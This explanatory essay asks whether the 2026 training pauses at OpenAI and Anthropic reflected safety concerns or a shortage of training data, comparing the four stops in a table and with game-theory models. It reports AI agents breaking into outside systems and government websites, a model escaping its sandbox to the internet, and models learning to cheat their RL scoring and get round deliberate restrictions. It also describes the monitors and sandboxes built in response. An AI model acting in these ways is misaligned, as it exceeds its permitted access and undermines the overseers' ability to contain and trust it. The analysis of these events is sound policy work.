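# Are voluntary safety pauses in frontier AI training credible, or do they hide a shortage of training data?

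## The claim, the doubt, and the stages of training that can be paused

A voluntary safety pause is an AI company's decision, not required by law, to stop or postpone part of the work on its most capable models because of the harm they might do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both announced such pauses. During tests of both companies' models, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Some observers took the pauses as a sign that a company will put safety before speed. Others suspected that safety was a pretext for a slowdown with other causes, including a lack of good new training data.

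On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

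The Conversation, an outlet in which academics write for general readers, answered with an article that also ran in EconoTimes as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). The article acknowledged the danger but pointed out that the labs had other reasons to want a pause. They must earn back the enormous sums they have spent, high-quality training data is getting harder to find, and data centres are hard to build fast enough. On this view, a coordinated safety pause could be "a convenient public reason for a plateau in ...". The part of the argument about data is the data-shortage explanation, which holds that training has slowed because good new material has run low, not because of concern for safety.

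The Conversation offered this as a possibility. It gave no evidence that any particular lab had run short of data, and it supported the claim of scarcity with a link to one research paper, first posted in 2022. It was also discussing a coordinated pause, which did not yet exist, rather than the stops OpenAI and Anthropic had already made on their own. Its premise that models had levelled off conflicts with Amodei's first reason for slowing down, which was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because AI systems now help build their successors. The same models can hardly have levelled off and sped up in the same months. But text could become scarce at one stage of training while another stage advances quickly, so it matters which stage a company stops.

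### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models that exist or are in training at a given time. To build one, engineers first gather web pages, books, computer code and licensed archives, then remove duplicates and junk. They count what is left in tokens, the short pieces into which software splits text before a model processes it. A token is about three quarters of an English word. This stage uses up text, most of which people wrote for other purposes, along with staff time and licence fees.

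In pretraining, which comes next, the model works through that text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow at each point. Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. Repeated over an enormous body of text, this teaches the model grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning. Pretraining uses tokens and compute. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a job takes, and a company buys it as chips, electricity and time. Running twice as many chips for the same number of weeks roughly doubles the compute.

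Developers track pretraining by watching the loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. After "The capital of France is", for example, the error is very small if the model puts nearly all its probability on "Paris" and large if it spreads the probability over fifty cities. Engineers measure the loss on held-out data, which is text kept out of training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising the answers. If a developer ran out of useful new text, the first sign should be a loss that falls more slowly than expected from the added compute.

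A pretrained model predicts text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains it to complete tasks. The model practises in RL environments, each of which pairs a task with a scoring method. For example, the task might be to repair a faulty program, scored by tests that pass once the program works. The model makes many attempts, and training shifts it towards those that scored well. RL needs far less human-written text than pretraining does, but it needs environments, as well as compute to generate every attempt. Safety measures need more compute still. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced its August stops, OpenAI put the compute used by its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting it.

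Sound environments can run short too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and that some rewarded cheating. When the company froze changes and reviewed its stock, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix.

Testing overlaps with training. In an evaluation, the model attempts tasks so that testers can learn what it can do and how it behaves, and nobody adjusts it afterwards. Evaluations take compute, staff time and often help from outside organisations. They also need a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which the model should not be able to reach the internet. Developers can undo some training because of what testers and monitors find. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL on a model named Mythos Preview,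 after signs that it was learning to fool its scoring, and resumed from an earlier saved copy.

Before customers see a model, the company's own staff use it for code and experiments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. Internal deployment uses compute but also contributes to research, so a model that is never released to the public can still speed up the building of the next one, which is the process that worries Amodei. Release, the last stage, uses additional compute to serve customers and brings in the revenue.

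A shortage of text would affect data collection and pretraining, but the stops that OpenAI and Anthropic described in August mostly affected RL, evaluations and jobs in which a model could run code. A company that had run out of good web text would have no obvious reason to halt RL for two weeks, and might rely on RL more. This is evidence against the data-shortage explanation for those stops, but it doesn't rule it out. OpenAI also wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which could include pretraining, and Anthropic had temporarily moved some researchers from pretraining to security work.

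### Four things that go by the name of a pause

Headlines in 2026 used "pause" for a stop at almost any of these stages. eWEEK, in *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), warned that OpenAI's pause was narrower than the word implies, because product work, most deployment and most research continued. Axios, in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), wrote more bluntly of the two companies that "neither is stopping." Four terms need separating.

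- A pause stops work that was under way, with the intention of resuming it. OpenAI halted RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- A delay moves a step to a later date while other work continues. OpenAI put its largest planned RL run on hold and trained at a smaller scale in the meantime.
- A withheld release keeps a trained model from the public. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of malicious uses, as mtslive recalled in *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*.
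- Pacing limits how fast capabilities grow without stopping all training. Amodei would have companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.

The last term, "pacing", is the loosest. Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it. Anthropic committed to taking only the first of the three steps in his plan on its own, which is to give such evaluators access close to an employee's. The other two depend on coordination among companies and then among governments. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI cited its two-week pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development". Anthropic uses the word both for one company's choices to put safety ahead of speed and for arrangements across the whole field that keep rivals from undercutting one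 another. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote on X that pacing is about labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not about a fixed delay.

More than 1,100 AI company employees had signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July. It asked the US government to support tools for slowing development, but did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". A chief executive can therefore sincerely endorse pacing without pausing any training run. Berkowitz made a similar point the morning after the September endorsements, when he wondered whether the four men agreed on what "slow" meant.

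The difference between withholding a model and pausing its training matters for safety. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but it doesn't stop the model from attacking other computers during training or testing. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal rulebook on dangerous capabilities, already drew this distinction. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deployment. At "Critical", the level above, it must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, went further and proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

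How much a pause hurts the company varies just as much. Withholding a release loses sales, but the company's researchers can still use the model. A halt to RL delays the next product, but the company can reassign the chips to pretraining or to paying customers. A long halt to pretraining would probably hurt most, since the later stages have nothing new to work on without a new base model. No lab has announced a long halt to pretraining in its published accounts of the summer.

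### Three questions that the debate runs together

People who ask whether a pause is credible may be asking any of three questions, which need different evidence: whether the pause happened, whether safety was the reason for it, or whether the company would pause again if it had more to lose by doing so.

A company's logs record which jobs ran on which chips and when, so an evaluator with access to them could determine in an afternoon or two whether a stop happened. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company says. eWEEK noted, for example, that OpenAI's August account was self-reported.

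A lab's motive for pausing is harder to establish. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, said in remarks that eWEEK relayed from The Verge that it is "always hard to tell from the outside if a lab is sincere". David Sacks, a former Trump official, proposed a crude test. According to Berkowitz, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their own favour. At most, this test gives grounds for doubting a lab that talks of slowing down and never does. It cannot show why a lab did slow down, because a lab short of text would slow down too.

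The third question is about the future, and a pause can satisfy the first question but not this one. Anthropic, for example, once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said in remarks carried by Firstpost that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Six months later, Anthropic reported that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Even if that report is wholly accurate and safety was the only motive, the company had already declined to bind itself to stop when a rival was pulling away, which is when stopping would hurt it most.

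On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities, and it slowed the release. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was reaching users by early September. OpenAI accepted a delay of about a month, but this again leaves open what it would do if the safety work needed a year. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and robustness of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its makers intend.

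Safety and a shortage of data can also both explain the same delay. Suppose a lab has planned a large pretraining run for October. Its data team reports that the new text will add little to what the last model learned. Separately, its security team asks for three months to rebuild the sandboxes. Management postpones the run and announces the security work. Everything in the announcement is true, but the lab also lost little by waiting because it had little useful new text. To judge how far safety drove the decision, one would need to know whether the lab would have waited even with plenty of good text, and whether it would have gone ahead in October if the sandboxes had already been sound. If it would have waited in both cases, either cause was enough by itself, and it would be wrong to call the delay a pretext or a sacrifice.

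Something close to this happened at Anthropic in April, though with RL environments instead of text. The company froze changes to its environments for about a month. Some of the faults it found taught models to cheat, which is a safety problem. Others were broken tasks, which even a developer with no interest in safety would have wanted to repair.

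## What was paused in 2026

Between July and the end of November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed training twice. Nearly all the dates and reasons come from the companies, and press reports contradict some of them.

### OpenAI in July and August

In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. OpenAI's response included the two-week pause that made headlines a month later.

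OpenAI wrote on 18 August that, immediately after the incident, it halted frontier-model inference in its research clusters (the banks of chips its researchers use) for any run that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. It restored restricted code execution "fairly quickly", then reviewed the halted jobs one by one. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed changes first. The halt probably also interrupted a good deal of reinforcement learning, since many of its tasks consist of writing and running code.

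OpenAI next paused some of its work on a single model, Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, and it paused all internal work on the model that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only the goal. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6-Sol, one level lower. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

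OpenAI was partly following its own rules when it paused. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as a commitment to pause development once a model is Critical. OpenAI's 2025 wording requires adequate safeguards, not a pause as such. A developer that already had those safeguards could continue, but one that lacked them, as OpenAI did in August, would have to stop the affected work until it had built them.

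OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the pause included training related to Astra and its future versions. Engineers used the time to strengthen the research environments, attack them in search of weaknesses (red-teaming) and extend the monitoring. OpenAI's 18 August post gives no start or end date but refers to the two weeks in the past tense, so the RL pause was probably over before the public heard of it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, dates OpenAI's first halt to July.

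OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold after the two-week pause ended. *Pacing our model development*, an item in OpenAI's policy newsletter, describes this hold as a separate measure. OpenAI would first train at a smaller scale, watch how the model behaved, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It did not say when the run would start or how much evidence would be enough. Sam Altman told the newsletter writer Alex Heath, in remarks that Axios relayed, that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". That may explain why the hold continued after the sandboxes were repaired.

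Other halted jobs had a more concrete condition for restarting: they had to move to a safer system. OpenAI now required stronger sandboxes for any job that ran code written by a model. It also required network barriers to keep a single break-in from opening a route to the internet. On 18 August some Astra training and evaluation already met the standard, but "a significant number of workloads" were still paused. Safety and alignment research had priority. Products, most other research and smaller RL runs had continued throughout.

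#### The cost of the August measures

OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not quantify either. The only number it published is about monitoring, which will keep using compute long after the two weeks.

The monitoring starts with small detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. These examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags something worrying. If the event looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the staff on call are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

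Before the summer, OpenAI had focused this kind of monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL runs. It now required the monitoring for any use of Astra with tools, and for all RL and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol used tools.

At the roughly 20% overhead mentioned earlier, 100 chips generating a model's attempts at its tasks need about 20 more to monitor those attempts, although OpenAI warned that the proportion varies a lot from job to job. The percentage is relative to the compute used to run models, not all the compute OpenAI owns, so ordinary pretraining, in which no model acts through tools, would add little or nothing to the monitoring compute.

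#### How the news came out, and how soon Astra followed

OpenAI disclosed these measures in stages. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, said at the Black Hat security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. The stop on Astra became public on 7 August, the day after OpenAI reached its assessment. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. The RL pause and the hold on the largest run became public on 18 August, when OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. Fortune also noted that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

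On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the first users were a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak access programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

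Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September heavy use of Astra had put so much pressure on OpenAI's compute that the company had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

Astra was first released 27 days after the warning about it and 16 days after the announcement of the RL pause. It had presumably finished most of its training before the pause began. The hold on the largest planned run is more likely to have delayed a later model than Astra, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much without knowing when that run was due or when it started.

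### Anthropic in the summer

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Reports differ on how many incidents led to its pause in some AI training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* mentions three incidents that Anthropic disclosed and, separately, unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes two incidents, one of which the Institute reported.

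Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running hacking tests on its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests too. It also switched off those models' higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Nolan's article describes this as a pause in the "training of unreleased models", which makes the pause sound broader than it was.

OpenAI had stopped all RL on particular models, whereas Anthropic stopped RL only in particular environments. Under Anthropic's arrangement, a model could keep practising mathematics while engineers closed the environments that gave it a network to explore. This kind of pause loses less training per week than a complete halt to RL on the same model. How much less depends on the share of training that took place in the risky environments, which can't be determined from Anthropic's description of them as "higher-risk".

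Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. Nolan describes the monitoring as a system that scans a model's actions as it works, blocks anything resembling an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Most RL had resumed by the start of September, but some high-risk environments were still off pending manual review or better monitoring tools.

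The pause's effect on Anthropic's other work is hard to separate from that of earlier security work. Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its previous work. But Nolan dates the start of the move to April, three months before the disclosures, so it was part of a longer security effort and should not be attributed entirely to the summer pause.

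#### Why the public learned of it late

Anthropic disclosed the pause on 1 September, about five weeks after the incidents became public. On 14 August, it had published a 186-page report on its safeguards. According to Axios, Anthropic's position was that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed those safeguards. When OpenAI announced its own pause four days after the report, Axios saw a reversal of roles, with Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious company, carrying on while OpenAI stopped.

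That contrast was wrong, or at least much too sharp. A pause of several weeks that began after incidents in late July must have still been in force on 14 August or have only just ended. Anthropic's two statements can both be true. The August report was about whether its models' growing abilities called for a pause, assuming the safeguards held, while the RL environments were off because some safeguards had failed. A reader of the August report would still have thought that Anthropic had stopped nothing.

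Anthropic also asked METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, to review the incidents. OpenAI had made a similar arrangement. According to Nolan, METR's review for Anthropic was about what the models had done, so it would not necessarily confirm which environments the company had switched off or for how long.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the changes of pace were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. In a post on X, Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, asked the companies to change pace "proactively" next time, before a model got out of hand.

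### OpenAI from 20 September to 1 October

The next pause was also reactive. On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI reached the public internet, although the company had meant to keep it offline. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later announced, in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that it was pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

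In the Associated Press, Condon connected the halt with a different set of events, reporting that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. But OpenAI's own report attributes the halt to the incident of 20 September, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also attributes it to unauthorised internet access. The government-website incidents may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, and were serious enough for it to warn the agencies concerned.

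#### How long it lasted and what it covered

OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. It wrote that it had stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause everything else. Condon reports that OpenAI made that decision on 25 September or shortly after. If that is right, the affected run was paused for eleven days and the rest of the work for about six.

It is also unclear whether pretraining stopped. If the words "with tool-use" apply only to inference, OpenAI halted all training of its most capable models, including any pretraining. If they also apply to training and evaluation, OpenAI halted only the work in which a model could act through tools, and pretraining could have continued because it involves no tools. IANS took the first reading and reported a pause in "training, evaluation and tool-based use".

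The incident fits the narrower reading better. OpenAI was worried about models getting out onto the internet, and stopping a pretraining run would do little to prevent that. A half-trained base model also might not count among the "most capable" ones. But a company that had just discovered a vulnerability in its network might well stop everything while it looked for others. Even on the broader reading, OpenAI stopped pretraining along with everything else, and for eleven days at most.

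Under either reading, researchers could still work on less capable models and could run the strongest ones without tools.

#### The conditions for restarting

The incident had invalidated part of OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the training was safe enough to go ahead. The safety case rested on two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, because the model did reach the internet.

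OpenAI therefore set two conditions for resuming. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming of the whole system. It was vaguer in its statement to the press, where it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". An outsider with access could check whether a particular gap was closed, but only OpenAI could say when it was confident. OpenAI also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed. On 28 September, with the pause still in force, it published its proposal on safety documentation for frontier RL runs.

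When work resumed, frontier training no longer had live internet access, and OpenAI had its strongest models test the containment continually. A central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That figure is not comparable with the half-hour limits of August, which cover the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do.

This time the public heard within about a week of the incident, while the stop was still in force. OpenAI published no estimate of lost compute or delay that would allow a comparison with August.

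#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September, three days before the pause ended, OpenAI said that it was also holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the one released at the start of the month. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the Wall Street Journal broke the news and the company then gave its reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

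The model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that tries another way when blocked will finish more of its work, but the obstacle is sometimes a deliberate restriction.

The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra was a withheld release, not a pause in training, though it overlapped with the September pause. OpenAI stopped training because a barrier around its models had failed, whereas it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved. The delay would have cost OpenAI some sales, though probably fewer than delaying GPT-6 Astra would have, since customers could still use GPT-6 Astra.

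### Anthropic's next model

On 30 November, Amodei set out a plan for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken on its own, including postponing pretraining. According to a paragraph reposted on the discussion site LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" because it had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time.

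The run had not begun, so this was a delay rather than a pause, despite the title of the LessWrong post. Six weeks before 1 January is 20 November, so either Anthropic had meant to start in the last third of November or the delay is longer than six weeks. Either way, when Amodei told the public, the original start date had already come or was at most hours away.

Amodei wrote that the delay was not prompted by any safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. It is the only one of the four stops without such a cause.

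Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that together make up the model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's restrictions. Improving security before pretraining makes sense because the company saves copies of the model during the run, and each is worth stealing. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. As with OpenAI's largest RL run, the company itself will judge when the work is good enough.

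#### Staff, releases and the 14-day wait

According to Constantin, dozens of Anthropic's technical staff had left capability teams for safety and security jobs in the preceding months, and more than 100 others were now moving, including several of the most senior capabilities leaders. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The transfers are a clearer sign of sacrifice than the date of a training run, because people working on security are not making the next model more capable.

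Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects attempts to use a model for harm. This delayed some launches. The restriction affects customers and revenue but does not directly affect when pretraining starts.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it internally for research aimed at making future models more capable. Without this fixed delay between generations, Anthropic could use each new model to help develop its successor as soon as it was ready, and each generation might arrive sooner than the last.

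Anthropic adopted the pause a few weeks after saying it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Amodei called it an experiment that might grow longer, and he wants the law to require a pause of roughly 60 to 90 days at first.

#### How much six weeks is worth

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the six weeks matter far less for safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that they delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he believes his group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

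The estimate is low because research carries on during the delay. Anthropic's staff, with help from its models, can spend those six weeks finding better training methods for the run that starts in January. The chips can stay in use too. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and compute for their later training. The next model could reach customers six weeks late while Anthropic's overall progress hardly slowed, so Amodei and Lifland may both be right.

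Lifland rates the 14-day wait more highly, provided that Anthropic maintains it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. He expects it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

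These figures are all medians of very wide ranges, from a model of something that has never happened. The AI Futures Project also wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, so it has reason to regard modest measures as inadequate. But the argument that research would carry on doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and it would apply to any delay to a single training run that doesn't also slow research.

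Nine months after Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause, Amodei presents these steps as the start of a framework that he wants Congress to impose on everyone. He doesn't regard them as a pause in AI development, which he still considers "both infeasible and undesirable". Lotz reported that on the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

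### Which stages stopped

Only the fourth stop specifically delayed pretraining, the stage that a shortage of text would affect most directly. In August OpenAI wrote that it had slowed "the pace of scaling", but the measures it listed concerned RL, evaluation and jobs with tools. Anthropic's summer pause covered RL environments and tests, and the September halt may or may not have affected pretraining.

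| | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage affected** | RL on models meant for release; the largest planned RL run; research jobs using code or tools | Higher-risk RL environments; hacking tests of unreleased models | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models; pretraining uncertain | Pretraining of the next model |
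| **Length** | Two weeks for RL; no end date given for the largest run | Several weeks; longer for some environments | 20 September to 1 October; the wider halt perhaps six days | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| **Trigger** | Hugging Face break-in; possible Critical hacking ability in Astra | Unauthorised actions by models during tests | A model in training reached the internet | No incident |
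| **What carried on** | Products, most research, smaller RL runs | RL in other environments | Work on less capable models; inference without tools | Research and development |
| **Condition for restarting** | Safer systems for halted jobs; more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes; manual review of some environments | Gap closed and more red-teaming done | Better security for the weights and better alignment |
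| **Known cost** | Unquantified delays; monitoring at about 20% of the inference compute monitored | Several weeks without the affected environments | Up to eleven days of halted work | A later start for the next model; over 100 technical staff moved |
| **Public told** | 7 and 18 August | 1 September, after most RL had resumed | About 26 September, during the halt | 30 November, during the delay |

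## Whether a company will keep a promise to stop

A company gives up almost nothing when it first promises to stop training if its models become too dangerous, because the danger is still hypothetical. The benefits start at once. Researchers who care about safety apply for jobs, legislators see less need to act, and rivals feel some pressure to match the promise. In his second essay, Amodei describes using that pressure deliberately. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

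Suppose that three years after making the promise, the company trains a model as dangerous as the one it had in mind. By then it has investors, data centres to pay for and a competitor a few weeks behind. The recruits drawn by the promise joined long ago, so the company no longer needs it to attract them. The company has to weigh what it would lose by stopping against the damage to its reputation if it carries on, and it may well carry on even though it made the promise in good faith. Economists call this a commitment problem. Anyone who foresees it will trust the promise less from the start, unless breaking it would do the company serious harm, in which case the promise is a credible commitment.

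A contract or a law can back a company's promise to stop, because a court can penalize the company for breaking it. A voluntary pause has neither, so whether a company stops depends mostly on whether stopping is in its interest at the time.

### An example with two companies

In a hypothetical example, two equally strong AI companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to stop training for a month. The table gives illustrative figures for the long-run profit each can expect, in billions of dollars, with A's first.

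| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **A continues** | 10, 3 | 6, 6 |

If B stops, A earns 8 by stopping too and 10 by continuing, because it wins customers while B is stopped. If B continues, A earns 3 by stopping and 6 by continuing. A earns more by continuing in either case, and so does B, so both continue and each earns 6. Each would have earned 8 if both had stopped, because neither would have fallen behind the other and both would have had time to fix faults that cost money later.

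This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July. The table implies that no company will ever stop alone, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did, so it must leave something out, such as the harm an accident does to the company that causes it.

Suppose A discovers a hole in its sandbox. If it keeps training, it has a 40% chance of an accident that would cost it $10 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, an expected loss of $4 billion. Stopping for a month to repair the hole would cut the chance to 5% and the expected loss to $0.5 billion, an expected saving of $3.5 billion. If B keeps training, stopping costs A $3 billion (6 minus 3), so A comes out $0.5 billion ahead. If B also stops, stopping costs A only $2 billion (10 minus 8), so A comes out $1.5 billion ahead.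 A is therefore better off stopping in either case.

To put this generally, let *p* be the probability of an accident if the company continues and *q* the probability if it stops for repairs. Let *L* be the company's own loss from an accident, and *V* the value of the lead it gives up by stopping. Stopping pays when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *V*.

At the end of the month, A has to decide again. The hole is now closed, and another month would cost at least another $3 billion. If further checks would cut the chance of an accident only from 5% to 3%, they would save an expected $0.2 billion, so A resumes training. A public promise to stay stopped would add the cost of breaking it to the left-hand side. If A put that cost at $1 billion, the left-hand side would total $1.2 billion, and A would still resume.

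*L* covers only the company's own loss. Suppose a different fault could cause an accident costing the public $100 billion and A $10 billion, and a month's stop would cut the chance of that accident by ten percentage points. Stopping would save the public $10 billion on average but save A only $1 billion, less than the $3 billion lead. A company can therefore stop too rarely even if it is honest with itself about the risk.

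*V* also varies. It is small if the nearest rival is far behind, or if the next training run would not have improved the model much, which could happen when a lab is short of training text. Such a lab gives up less by waiting, so a smaller danger is enough to make it stop. Its concern for safety may be sincere, but its pause is weaker evidence of how much it would sacrifice for safety.

### What the example predicts

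A company that follows this rule will stop unilaterally when something, usually an incident, raises its estimate of *p*, and will restart around the time it finishes the repair. It will try to stop only the risky jobs. It will not stay stopped for many months while a close rival continues.

Most of what happened in 2026 fits this analysis. Three of the four stops followed incidents, and most of the halted work resumed within weeks. OpenAI set no end date for the hold on its largest planned RL run, but it went ahead with smaller runs in the meantime, which kept *V* down.

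Anthropic's delay to pretraining fits less well because no incident at the company preceded it, but a company can raise its estimate of *p* without having an accident itself. In September, Amodei had urged every frontier company to act as if OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

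The length of the delay fits the prediction better than its cause does. The gap between Anthropic's own 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require also fits better. If every company has to wait, Anthropic can ask for a delay four to six times as long without losing ground to the others.

### More competitors, and what they know

The pressure to continue usually grows when there are more than two companies. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates by how much, using a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's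 AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

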